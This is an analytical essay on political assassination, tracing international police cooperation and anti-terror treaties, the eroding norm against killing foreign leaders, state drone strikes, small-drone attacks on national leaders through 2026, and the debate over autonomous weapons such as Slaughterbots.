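Deflem argues that police forces cooperated best once they did so as professionals, independently of their governments. In 1914 a congress in Monaco tried and failed to organize cooperation against ordinary crime through international law. In September 1923 the police held their own congress in Vienna, where more than 130 delegates founded the International Criminal Police Commission, the forerunner of Interpol, through resolutions instead of a treaty (Advance's *In 1923, the World Wasn’t Global Yet — But Fugitives Were*).

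The anti-anarchist campaign had helped prepare for this by creating central offices, shared methods and the habit of direct correspondence. The connection is somewhat uncertain, however. The habit did not begin with assassinations, because governments had been sharing information about political opponents since at least the 1850s, when a union of German police forces pursued liberals and socialists.

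The new commission also moved away from political crime and concentrated on criminals such as counterfeiters and thieves. This helped it survive among governments that disagreed about politics, but made it less useful for protecting leaders. Interpol's constitution now forbids it from taking part in political matters. Police bulletins can still show an assassin's face, but countries that disagree over whether a killing was justified can avoid helping one another, as they could in the 1850s.

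### Marseille and the conventions that followed

On October 9, 1934, Vlado Chernozemski, a Bulgarian revolutionary, shot and killed King Alexander of Yugoslavia, who was being driven through Marseille on a state visit. Louis Barthou, the French foreign minister, also died, apparently from a stray police bullet. Chernozemski had trained gunmen for the Ustaša, a Croatian nationalist movement that wanted to break up Yugoslavia. Jensen writes that Mussolini supported the plot.

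Two organizers of the Marseille assassination, Ante Pavelić and Eugen Kvaternik, were in Italy. France requested their extradition, but an Italian court refused on the ground that the crime was political. The attentat clause had been invented to prevent such refusals, and the victim in this case was a reigning king. Extradition had worked fairly well against anarchists because no government wanted to shelter them, but Italy had helped Pavelić and Kvaternik's movement. A French court sentenced Pavelić to death in his absence in 1936, and five years later he became dictator of a new Croatian state under Axis protection.

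The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had more success with the immediate crisis. Yugoslavia blamed Hungary, which had also sheltered Ustaša camps, and some people feared another Sarajevo. The League's council negotiated a mild rebuke for Hungary, and both sides accepted it. This peaceful settlement depended partly on leaving Italy, the more powerful sponsor, alone. France and Britain did not want to antagonize Mussolini, so Italy's role went largely unexamined.

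The League then drafted a convention against terrorism, which it completed in November 1937. The convention required states to punish attacks on heads of state and public officials and to deny plotters the use of their territory. Earlier legal definitions, written with anarchists in mind, had described terrorism as an attack on all social organization. That description did not fit the Ustaša, who wanted a state of their own, so the convention defined terrorism as criminal acts directed against a state. Only India ratified it, and it never came into force.

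The United Nations adopted a more modest treaty in December 1973, after a series of attacks on diplomats. It covers "internationally protected persons", who include diplomats, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. A country that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, so a government that is reluctant to hand him over may not simply let him go. Most countries have joined.

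But the treaty protects political leaders only while they are abroad, along with any family members accompanying them. It would have covered Alexander in Marseille but not Barthou, who was at home. It would not have covered any of the seven rulers and consorts whom anarchists killed between 1894 and 1912, because six were in their own countries and Elisabeth was traveling without the emperor.

Assassins seldom killed heads of state abroad before or after the 1973 treaty, so there is too little evidence to measure its effect on such killings. One later victim was Cyprien Ntaryamira, the president of Burundi, who died in April 1994 when attackers shot down the Rwandan president's plane over Kigali. No court has convicted anyone of that attack. The treaty is more likely to have mattered for diplomats, who live abroad for years at a time. It gives police and prosecutors a clear duty after an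 attack, though a government that organized the killing can still hide the people responsible.

### The norm against killing foreign leaders

Alongside these treaties, governments developed a fairly recent unwritten rule against assassinating one another's leaders. Philip II offered a public reward for killing William of Orange in 1580, and Venice's ruling council regularly considered proposals to poison its enemies. By 1806 attitudes had changed so much that when a man offered to kill Napoleon, the British foreign secretary, Charles James Fox, detained him and warned the French government, although the two countries were at war.

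The political scientist Ward Thomas, in *Norms and Security* (2000), attributes the change partly to moral ideas and partly to power. Large states could fight their rivals openly with armies. Assassination was a cheap alternative for those who could not, so a rule against it benefited large states. The Christian Science Monitor's *State-sponsored assassination* (2020), drawing on Cronin, offers a similar explanation but dates the change to the later nineteenth century, when governments were trying to outlaw the killing of rulers by anyone.

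The earlier date fits Fox's warning better. It also fits the lull in assassinations that Ford found between 1650 and 1789, and Eisner's finding that neighboring rulers had been among the most frequent killers of medieval kings. The norm may therefore have saved some rulers. But it could equally have resulted from more secure succession, since a state gains less from murdering a king when an undisputed heir will immediately replace him.

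Governments also broke the rule in secret. In 1975 a US Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed CIA plots against foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. Castro survived every plot, and Lumumba's Congolese and Belgian enemies killed him before the CIA could. The committee condemned assassination as wrong and unreliable, according to Andris Banka, a researcher on US security policy. In 1976 President Gerald Ford ordered that no government employee should "engage in, or conspire to engage in, political assassination". Later presidents kept the ban but dropped the word "political".

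The order seems to have restrained the United States for 25 years, even though it never defined assassination and a president can change it without asking Congress. The Church Committee found at least eight plots against Castro between 1960 and 1965. Banka identifies two notable attempts to kill an individual between 1976 and 2001: the bombing of Muammar Gaddafi's compound in Libya in 1986 and the missile strikes aimed at Osama bin Laden in 1998. The comparison is rough because secret plots might still come to light. Embarrassment over the failed plots may have had as much effect as the order.

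The restraint ended with the September 11 attacks. Within days, President George W. Bush signed a secret order that removed the earlier barriers, and the United States began hunting members of al-Qaida around the world. Banka thinks it would have done this even without armed drones, but that drones made the killings more frequent by making them easier and safer for the attacker. Barack Obama approved some 500 drone operations, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Almost all the targets belonged to armed groups, so officials could say the United States was at war and the ban on assassination did not apply.

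In January 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general, in Iraq, although it was not at war with Iran. American officials called the strike self-defense against an imminent attack, and the UN's investigator of unlawful killings said they had provided too little evidence for that. The norm against assassination had lasted longest for heads of state, but in February 2026 the United States and Israel openly killed Iran's supreme leader.

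Governments still describe targeted killings as self-defense or acts of war, which suggests that the word "assassination" keeps some of its stigma. That stigma may not protect the next target, but it gives other states a standard by which to criticize the killers.

The killings of 2026 suggest that the norm against assassination is not reviving. The Christian Science Monitor suggested in 2020 that it might, because armed drones were reaching weaker states and militant groups and the great powers might again decide that assassination was too dangerous to tolerate. The governments that met in Rome in 1898 all feared anarchist attackers, and none of them was using anarchists to kill its rivals. States that want a rule against killing leaders with drones would need the agreement of governments that already do it, and talks on autonomous weapons face much the same obstacle.

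## How have drones been used against leaders so far?

The United States has used large drones to kill al-Qaida leaders since 2002, and it used one to kill Soleimani in 2020. Armed groups and private citizens can buy small drones. Attackers have used these against national leaders at least four times since 2018, and all four leaders survived.

Some drones fly a preset route to fixed coordinates without a pilot, but they are not autonomous because they cannot look for a person or follow one. Attackers can hit a leader's house with such a drone without knowing whether the leader is at home.

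### Killings by states

In February 2002 the CIA fired a missile from a drone at three men in eastern Afghanistan, apparently because one of them was tall and looked like Osama bin Laden. Local people told journalists that the men had been collecting scrap metal. That November the agency used a drone to kill Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, an al-Qaida leader in Yemen, and the other men in his car. It was the first known targeted killing by an American drone away from a battlefield.

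These are some of the best-known people whom states have killed from a distance since then:

| Date | Target | Attacker | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, al-Qaida leader in Yemen | United States | Remotely piloted drone |
| September 2011 | Anwar al-Awlaki, American cleric with al-Qaida in Yemen | United States | Remotely piloted drone |
| May 2016 | Akhtar Mansour, head of the Taliban | United States | Remotely piloted drone |
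| April 2018 | Saleh al-Samad, head of the Houthi government in Yemen | Saudi-led coalition | Reportedly a remotely piloted drone |
| January 2020 | Qassem Soleimani, Iranian general | United States | Remotely piloted drone |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iranian nuclear scientist | Israel, by most accounts | Reportedly a remotely operated gun |
| July 2022 | Ayman al-Zawahiri, head of al-Qaida | United States | Remotely piloted drone |
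| February 2026 | Ali Khamenei, supreme leader of Iran | Israel, with American intelligence | Long-range missiles, after crewed jets took off |

Everyone in the table died, but a list of famous victims leaves out failed strikes. In January 2006 the CIA tried to kill Zawahiri in a Pakistani village, but he was not there, and the strike killed more than a dozen villagers. Governments do not publish complete lists of such failures, so nobody can calculate, as Jones and Olken did for guns and bombs, how often these drones kill their targets.

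American strikes also killed people who were not the intended targets. In *Rogues with Robots*, Moreland (2025) describes the deaths of four US citizens, one of them sixteen years old, in Yemen and Pakistan between 2009 and 2011. Eric Holder, then attorney general, told Congress that three of the four deaths were unintentional.

Of the people killed by drones, al-Samad came closest to being a national leader. He chaired the council that governed the part of Yemen controlled by the Houthis, a rebel movement, which included the capital and much of the country's population. But few governments recognized that council, and the movement's real leader was Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, so a count like Jones and Olken's would probably not include al-Samad.

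Most of the drones in the table flew over places where nobody was able or willing to shoot them down, which may be why they look so effective when the United States uses them. These cases are much weaker evidence of how a drone would fare near a president with working air defenses.

### The gun that killed Fakhrizadeh

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past work on nuclear weapons, was fatally shot on a road east of Tehran on November 27, 2020. Iranian officials first described a gunfight with several attackers, and later a gun controlled by satellite. *The New York Times* reported in September 2021 that an Israeli team had fired a machine gun by remote control from outside Iran, and that software had corrected the operator's aim.

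A senior officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards went further and said that the gun had used artificial intelligence to pick out Fakhrizadeh's face. Iran had a motive to exaggerate what the weapon could do, since its guards had failed to protect him. According to the *Times*, people identified him and a person decided to fire. If that is right, software helped with the shooting but did not choose the victim, so the gun was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used for drones. It is still the closest thing to one in any well-documented assassination.

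The operation was also expensive and complex, requiring agents inside Iran, months of preparation and knowledge of where Fakhrizadeh would be. Remote control kept the attackers away from the scene.

### How Khamenei died

No drone appears in the published accounts of the killing of Ali Khamenei, the most important recent assassination. According to *Thought they'd never be caught* (Williams, 2026), long-range missiles hit the leader's compound in central Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on February 28, a little over two hours after Israeli jets took off.

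The CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and learned that he would meet senior officials there that day. Israel had reportedly hacked Tehran's road cameras years earlier and used them to identify his guards and learn their routines. The strike also killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the defense minister and several members of Khamenei's family, including an infant granddaughter.

Khamenei, who lost the use of his right arm in a 1981 bombing, was careful about his safety. He never left Iran in more than 36 years as supreme leader, television rarely carried his speeches live, and he reportedly moved to a bunker during the war with Israel in June 2025. These precautions had worked against ordinary assassins, but his bodyguards could not stop missiles.

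The killing of Khamenei is a poor guide to what individuals could do, and could lead us to overestimate or underestimate them. It relied on resources beyond the reach of a small group, above all an air force. But it also relied on intelligence, which matters less against leaders who appear in public. Enemies need spies to find a reclusive leader, but not to find a president who has announced a rally.

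### Four small-drone attacks on national leaders

The four cases below are all serious attempts. The list is probably incomplete, especially for countries at war.

| Date | Target | Attacker | Control | Outcome | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela | Individuals, according to the government | Disputed | Unhurt, several soldiers injured | One drone exploded in the air and one hit a building |
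| November 2021 | Mustafa al-Kadhimi, Iraq | Unknown, militias suspected | Unknown | Slightly hurt, several guards wounded | Guards shot down two of three drones |
| July 2024 | Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, Sudan | Rival force suspected, which denied it | Unknown | Unhurt, five others killed | Unclear |
| October 2024 | Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel | Hezbollah | Probably preprogrammed | Unhurt | He was away from home |

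Two drones were used to attack Maduro on August 4, 2018, while he was addressing National Guard troops in Caracas. One exploded above the soldiers and the other crashed into an apartment block two streets away, according to NDTV's *Three Get 30 Years In Jail For Failed Drone Attack*. In August 2022 a Venezuelan court sentenced 17 people. Twelve received the maximum of 30 years, according to Briefly's *Up to 30 years in jail for ex-MP, 16 others* (2022).

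Those verdicts are weak evidence of who carried out the attack. The best-known defendant was Juan Requesens, a former opposition lawmaker, who was sentenced to eight years. *Venezuela opposition leader sentenced to 8 years in prison* (Sequera, 2022) reported that his family and the opposition leader Juan Guaidó denied he took part. The government blamed Colombia and the United States. A UN working group called the arrests of two other defendants arbitrary. A little-known group calling itself the Soldados de Franelas, or Soldiers in T-shirts, claimed the attack on social media, but such a claim is easy to make.

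Some Venezuelans suspected that the government had staged the attack to win support, according to 10News' *Venezuela opposition leader sentenced to prison, convicted in alleged drone assassination plot*. Nobody could verify the videos that spread online. But state media's pictures showed troops running away from the parade, which seems an odd thing for a government to stage, so somebody probably did try to kill Maduro. It is less clear how the attackers controlled the drones. Moreland calls them GPS-guided, which may mean they followed a preset route, while other reports described operators steering them from nearby.

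In an attack on November 7, 2021, three drones flew at the Baghdad home of al-Kadhimi, then Iraq's prime minister. Suspicion fell on militias close to Iran, whose political allies had just lost seats in an election and whose supporters had clashed with the police two days before. Nobody has admitted to the attack, and Iraq never publicly proved who was responsible.

Drones struck an army graduation ceremony in eastern Sudan on July 31, 2024, while General al-Burhan, who has led the country's military government since 2021, was there. Most observers suspected the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army in a civil war, but the group denied responsibility. This was perhaps the most dangerous of the four attacks, because he was present and people around him died.

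Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, claimed responsibility for a drone attack on Netanyahu's private house in Caesarea on October 19, 2024. One of three drones launched from Lebanon hit the house, and Israel shot down the other two. Neither Netanyahu nor his wife was there. The attack showed that Hezbollah could hit a particular house in a country with some of the world's best air defenses, but killing Netanyahu would also have required hitting it while he was home.

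### Claims about Putin and Zelensky

Russia has twice accused Ukraine of using drones to try to kill Vladimir Putin. In May 2023 two drones exploded over the Kremlin at night, when Putin was elsewhere. Ukraine denied responsibility, but American officials told reporters that a Ukrainian special unit was probably behind the attack. Whoever sent the drones may have wanted to embarrass Putin rather than kill him, since he was unlikely to be under the Kremlin dome at that hour.

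The other accusation came in December 2025, during peace talks, when Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Ukraine had sent 91 drones at Putin's residence in the Novgorod region. Ukraine called this a lie, and American intelligence reportedly found that Ukraine had not targeted the residence. The tally of four leaves out both episodes because counting them as attempts would mean taking one side's word during a war.

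Russia has launched tens of thousands of drones at Ukrainian cities, including Kyiv, where President Volodymyr Zelensky works. Nobody outside the Russian command can say whether any of them was aimed at him. In June 2025 the head of Ukraine's security service said Ukraine and Poland had stopped a Russian plan to kill Zelensky at an airport in Poland, and that the plotters had considered using a drone or a sniper. If his account is accurate, intelligence work stopped the plot before anyone launched a drone.

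### Officials below the top

Small drones have killed people of lower rank. In January 2019 the Houthis exploded a drone above a military parade at al-Anad air base in Yemen. It fatally wounded Mohammad Saleh Tamah, the government's head of military intelligence, and killed several soldiers. In October 2025 a drone killed Vladimir Leontyev, the Russian-installed head of the occupied Ukrainian town of Nova Kakhovka. Russian officials blamed Ukraine.

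In October 2023, drones bombed a graduation ceremony at the military academy in Homs, Syria, minutes after the defense minister had left. The attack killed about 90 people, by the government's count.

These cases come from countries at war, where soldiers use small drones every day and a parade ground or an occupied town is within reach of the front. The anarchists' bombs were likewise deadlier to Russian officials just below the top than to rulers.

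Elsewhere, groups with armed drones have mostly kept killing politicians with guns. Criminal gangs in Mexico and guerrillas in Colombia have dropped explosives from drones on soldiers, police and rivals. But in 2025, gunmen killed two politicians who had bodyguards. A teenager with a pistol shot Miguel Uribe, a Colombian senator who hoped to become president, in June, and Uribe died two months later. In November, a gunman killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan in western Mexico, at a public festival.

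In July 2018, a month before the attack on Maduro, someone landed a drone carrying grenades at the home of Baja California's public security chief in Tecate, Mexico. The grenades did not go off, and the police thought they might have been a warning. Such threats are hard to classify because the sender shows that he can reach the house without necessarily trying to kill anyone.

Other people have flown drones near leaders to make a point. A member of Germany's Pirate Party landed one in front of Chancellor Angela Merkel at a campaign rally in 2013. In 2015 a man protesting nuclear power put a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, where it went unnoticed for about two weeks. Moreland lists this among attacks with radioactive material, but the amount was harmless and the prime minister was abroad when staff found it. The two stunts are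 better evidence about security than about attackers' intentions.

The idea of killing a prominent person with a remote-controlled aircraft is older than the modern quadcopter. Moreland writes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway, tried to kill the head of a rival organization with a remote-controlled helicopter in 1994. According to other accounts, the cult's helicopters crashed in trials, so it may never have attempted an attack.

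### The plot against the White House fight night

On June 14, 2026, Trump sat in the front row at UFC Freedom 250, a cage-fighting show on the White House lawn. Two days later, federal prosecutors announced charges against five men accused of planning to attack it. They alleged that the group meant to use small drones with explosives, followed by snipers (Justice Department, *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot to Attack*).

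The FBI learned of the plot because a family called the police. Tycen Proper, 19, lived with his parents in Ohio. His mother was alarmed by his gun purchases and the people he was talking to online, according to an affidavit quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FBI thwarted attack targeting White House UFC show, director says* (2026). Officers went to the house on June 10, four days before the event, and took him to a hospital.

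Investigators interviewed Proper the next day. They said he admitted to planning an attack with others but denied intending to shoot anyone himself. His phone held a group chat with about 19 people, and agents used the messages to find other suspects. They arrested four more men that weekend.

Prosecutors charged two more men in the following week. One had experience of making and flying drones, according to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*. On July 9 a grand jury in Columbus, Ohio, indicted eight men together, including a new defendant, Chandler Scaggs, whom prosecutors described as one of the intended snipers. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026) sets out two charges:

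- **Conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists**, with a maximum of 15 years in prison.
- **Conspiracy to commit murder on federal territory and to murder a federal official**, with a maximum of life.

The alleged targets included Trump, the vice president, the prime minister of Israel and Elon Musk. The group seems to have shared no single cause. In *5 charged in plot to attack Trump's UFC event, DOJ says*, Majumdar (2026) describes chat members who were angry at the government, at its handling of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and at a supposed elite that eats children. Proper's messages focused on antisemitic grievances. Prosecutors say at least one of the men hoped to bring down the government.

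It is hard to tell how close they came. The Justice Department's accounts of the searches list rifles, pistols, ammunition, body armor, night-vision goggles and 3D printers, but no finished explosive drone. One defendant allegedly wrote that he had one drone and was working on more, and another allegedly accepted a 3D printer to make them. The department did not publish a full inventory, so a finished explosive drone may still have existed. The charges do not require one, because conspiracy is a crime before anyone builds or uses a weapon.

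Officials have given different impressions of the danger. The deputy director of the Secret Service said the event "was never at risk", because investigators had acted in time. Dominick Gerace, the US attorney in Ohio, thought it pretty likely that one or more people would have driven to Washington to do something. Scaggs's lawyer, quoted in AP's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026), contrasted the severity of the charges with his client's naivety.

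Proper and Scaggs pleaded not guilty on July 16, and the judge set their trial for September 14. Courts often postpone trials with many defendants. The charges remain allegations, and the law presumes all eight men innocent.

If prosecutors are right, this was the most serious known plan by American civilians to use drones against a president, though it was a foiled plot and not a serious attempt. A worried mother ended it, and drone-detection equipment played no part. Plots failed in similar ways long before drones. Hans Hansz's plan to kill William of Orange collapsed in 1583 because he confided in the wrong man, and a chat with 19 members offers many more chances to do that.

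### Sightings and warnings in 2026

Three other episodes this year have added to the fear of drones, and the public evidence for each is thin.

In March, US officials detected several unidentified drones in one night over Fort McNair, the Army base in Washington where Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, live. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drones over base where Rubio, Hegseth live raise security concerns* cites three unnamed people who had been briefed. Officials had not worked out where the drones came from, and had considered moving the two men but not done so.

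The United States was at war with Iran at the time, so an Iranian operation is conceivable, but nobody reported that the drones were armed, and a hobbyist or a journalist could have flown them. Trump's guards had also encountered unidentified drones repeatedly during the 2024 campaign, including at a press conference in Los Angeles and along a motorcade route in Pennsylvania. Nobody has reported an attack involving those drones.

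In August, an explosive drone turned up at a German airport. American intelligence suspects that Russia was behind it, according to a report described in *US intelligence suspects Russia behind explosive drone plot* (Knox, 2026). Sabotage of the airport is at least as plausible a purpose as assassination, so the case does not count as an attack on a leader unless evidence of an intended victim emerges.

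The most alarming of the three cases has the weakest evidence. In November, IBTimes UK's *A Plot to Kill Trump From the Sky?* (2026) described reports that Israeli intelligence had warned the United States of a possible Iranian drone plot against Trump and other senior officials. The authorities had not confirmed it. Israel had also supplied the warning that led the Secret Service to switch Trump's plane in Ankara in July, and American intelligence officials rated that warning as low confidence. Iran has an obvious motive after the killing of Khamenei, and the new warning could be right even if Israel has an interest in giving it. The Secret Service has to take it seriously, but historians should wait for confirmation before counting it as a plot.

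### The tally and the fear

By this count, small drones have killed no national leader, though they have killed a few generals and local officials in wars. No attacker is known to have used an autonomous drone against a leader. At least one of the four attacks probably used a preprogrammed drone, and there is no sign that software found or followed the target in the others.

Four failures are weak evidence of how deadly small drones are. If drones killed as often as guns do, in 31 percent of serious attempts, the chance of all four leaders surviving would be about 23 percent. At the 7 percent that Jones and Olken found for explosives, it would be about 75 percent. The record fits the rate for explosives somewhat better than the rate for guns, but it does not rule out either.

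The world has about 190 national leaders, so August 2018 to December 2026 covers nearly 1,600 leader-years. The four drone attempts in that time come to about 0.25 per 100 leader-years, compared with about 1.2 for all weapons in 2004. If the rate for all weapons hasn't changed, drones account for perhaps a fifth of serious attempts. That is a large share for a weapon hardly used this way a decade ago, though much of it comes from groups at war that would otherwise have attacked with rockets or mortars.

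Guns have remained the main threat to leaders. Gunmen killed Jovenel Moïse, the president of Haiti, at his home in 2021, and a man with a pistol badly wounded Robert Fico, the prime minister of Slovakia, in 2024. Moreland counts more than twenty high-profile assassination attempts by armed groups between 2000 and 2024, over half of them successful, though that rate is probably inflated because people are more likely to remember successful attempts. None of the national leaders killed in those attempts was killed by a small drone.

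Thomas Crooks flew his own drone near the rally in Butler a couple of hours before he shot Trump with a rifle. Explosives are much harder to get than guns in the United States, so his choice of weapon may reflect the availability of guns more than the limits of drones. Still, nobody acting alone is known to have attacked a national leader with an armed drone, although Welsh and many others expect drones to empower lone attackers.

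Moreland's argument that drone attacks are hard to attribute has better support, since it fits three of the four cases. Hezbollah claimed its attack, but the attackers in Iraq and Sudan never identified themselves. In Venezuela, neither the group's claim on social media nor the verdicts settled who was responsible. By contrast, police or bystanders caught nearly all the anarchists who killed rulers.

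The uncertainty also helps governments. After a shooting, there is usually a gunman whom investigators can identify. A drone leaves debris, and a government can blame whomever it likes for sending it. Russia's accusation about the Novgorod residence came at a convenient moment in the peace talks. Future counts of drone attacks on leaders will probably include more false or exaggerated cases than past counts of pistol attacks do.

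It is also early, since ready-to-fly quadcopters reached ordinary shops only around 2013, some thirteen years ago. Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and as late as 1880 it had never killed a ruler. The People's Will killed Alexander II in 1881, fourteen years after the patent, but once the group took up dynamite it needed only about sixteen months and three attacks. Outside a war, no group is known to have pursued one leader with drones in that way.

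## What would autonomy change?

No attacker is known to have used an autonomous drone against a leader. Most of the evidence about what these drones can do comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies have tested them on targets very different from a president. Piloted drones already let an attacker stay away from the scene. In principle, autonomy also removes the need for a radio link that defenders could detect and lets one person launch more drones than a pilot could steer, and software might be able to pick out a particular person.

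### What autonomous drones had done by late 2026

Until recently, the Russian and Ukrainian armies used artificial intelligence at scale only for the "last mile" of a drone attack, in which a pilot chose the target and software kept the drone on it. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes an attack on July 6, 2026, in which Russian operators sent a drone toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, and left it to choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

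Ukrainian officials and experts examined the wreckage and concluded that nobody had steered the drone. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same New York Times investigation, it flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent any radio signal. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing this finding, but the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two similar drones had carried one of its small computers. The three victims were not the software's target and died because the drone missed. The attack is therefore good evidence that Russia has removed the pilot, but no evidence that a drone can find a chosen person.

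Other reports are harder to check. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten drones killed Russian soldiers in a mid-2024 test with no human involved in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and officially does not use such weapons. Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russia's V2U drone found no equipment for an operator to control it, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. In 2025 Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that three Ukrainian drones jointly determined when to strike a Russian position that soldiers had apparently chosen.

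There is much less public evidence that a drone can recognize a particular person. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces before it fires. But detecting a face is much easier than identifying whose it is, and an army that wants to hit any enemy soldier doesn't need to identify individuals. The Turkish company STM has advertised face recognition on its Kargu drone, but that is weak evidence that it would work on a moving person in a crowd.

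### Pistols, dynamite and drones compared

| | Pistol | Dynamite | Autonomous drone | Evidence for the drone by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the scene | A few paces | A throw, or farther if the bomber left a device | Potentially many miles | Shown in war |
| Risk of capture | Very high | High for throwers, lower for those who left a device | Probably lower | Forecast, since no known assassin has used one |
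| Need for a willing killer | Someone who will shoot in person | Someone who will throw or plant the bomb | Someone who will launch it | Shown in war |
| Attacks one person can launch | Usually one | A few | Possibly many | Armies have launched groups, no individual has |
| Recognizing an individual | By eye | By eye if thrown, not at all if left | By software | Companies advertise it, but no documented killing has shown it |
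| Tracing the sender | Easy, because police usually had the gunman | Harder, from fragments and sellers | Hard, from wreckage and purchases | Investigators have learned a lot from wreckage |

An attacker who strikes from a distance is harder to capture, and capture used to prevent second attempts. An attacker whom the police cannot find may try again, as the People's Will did against Alexander II. At the 7 percent lethality of past bombs, five independent attempts would kill a leader about 30 percent of the time, and ten slightly more than half the time. These figures are probably too high, because guards would take more care after the first attempt, but repeated attempts would still make an unreliable weapon more dangerous.

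Autonomy would also reduce the number of people a plot needs. Gaspar Anastro had to find a clerk to shoot William of Orange after his bookkeeper refused. Each extra recruit might also talk, as Hans Hansz and Captain Gott did. An autonomous drone would remove the risk that the killer refuses or confesses, but somebody would still have to obtain, prepare and launch it. The reduction is therefore largest for an organization that would otherwise have to recruit a killer, and small for a lone attacker.

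Software that recognizes people would probably matter less for presidents than for other people, because an attacker already knows where a president will be once a rally is announced. People without a public schedule or guards are harder to find, and software that could find them would remove some of the protection that anonymity gives them.

Mistakes could limit this. If software wrongly matched one face in a thousand, it would mistake about five people in a crowd of 5,000 for the intended victim. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, raised a related problem in Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). He said that even a tiny error rate produces many errors across 10,000 drones, and that drones that share information could pass one mistake to all the others. But an attacker might not care about such errors. The bombers of the nineteenth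 century killed many bystanders, and some carried on regardless.

It is unclear how well investigators could trace an autonomous drone to its sender. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, expects autonomous weapons to leave little forensic evidence, since there may be no operator's log or video feed. In Zaporizhzhia, however, experts recovered images and code that indicated which objects the drone was meant to attack. This evidence helped them understand how the weapon worked, but everyone already knew which army had sent it. The drone's computer was an ordinary commercial product that anyone can buy from resellers, so in peacetime it would not have identified the sender.

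The explosive drone at Leipzig airport in August is a better test because it was outside the war zone. The trade site DroneXL reports that American intelligence has tied it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but concedes that attribution is the hard part. In this case a well-funded government agency suspects another government, and investigators would have less to go on if the attacker were a careful individual.

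### The *Slaughterbots* debate

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and other campaigners released the film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In the film, tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill people, including members of Congress from one party. Russell appears at the end to ask for a ban.

Russell's argument is mainly about how many drones a small group could use. Each piloted drone needs a pilot, so a small group can use only a few at a time. Autonomous drones need no pilots, and copying their software costs almost nothing. The size of an attack would then depend on how many drones the group could buy or make, rather than how many people it could recruit. If software could also select victims by appearance, a small group could kill thousands of chosen people, or everyone who looked a certain way. In Breaking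 Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, Russell said that full autonomy creates "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon group behind American policy on autonomous weapons, replied in December 2017. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), on the website of his think tank, the Center for a New American Security, he called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that Scharre thought the story needed:

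- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defense against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful. He expected defenses to improve along with the threat, because a bigger threat gives more people reason to invest in stopping it. In a further reply, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he observed that the two sides largely agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react.

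Others doubted that killers would turn to drones. Peter Lee, who teaches politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, pointed out that people had committed mass murder with machetes, rifles and ordinary vehicles, all cheaper than a custom-made drone. Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, who supported a ban, also expected small arms to remain the main weapons of political violence for some time. Since then, gunmen have killed far more politicians outside war zones than drones have, which is consistent with both views.

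Russell and Scharre disagreed about thousands of drones, but an assassin might need only one. Scharre wrote that the technology for crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, likewise saw no obvious way to prevent people from making a few. He thought small numbers would not be very different from piloted drones, except that remote assassination could become more of a problem because there would be no communication link to jam or trace. Their dispute therefore barely addresses the danger to individual leaders, and Scharre's reply is less reassuring about that danger than it first seems.

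The evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports each of them. Russell was right that the pilot would disappear and that the parts would be cheap. The computers found in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each. In 2022 Founders Pledge cited an estimate that AI could bring the cost of killing one person in war below $400, and it now puts the figure for Ukraine's drones at around $1,000. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) compares 117 drones, at an estimated $300 each or $35,000 in total, with the $7 billion worth of Russian bombers and other aircraft they might destroy. The $35,000 leaves out the intelligence service that planned the operation, which a terrorist group would find hardest to copy.

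Scharre's assumption that weapons can be kept from terrorists also looks somewhat weaker now. Russell cites United Nations findings that Kargu drones reached armed groups and were used in Libya in 2020, despite an arms embargo. Governments now make small drones in enormous quantities, although they intend them for the battlefield, not for massacring civilians.

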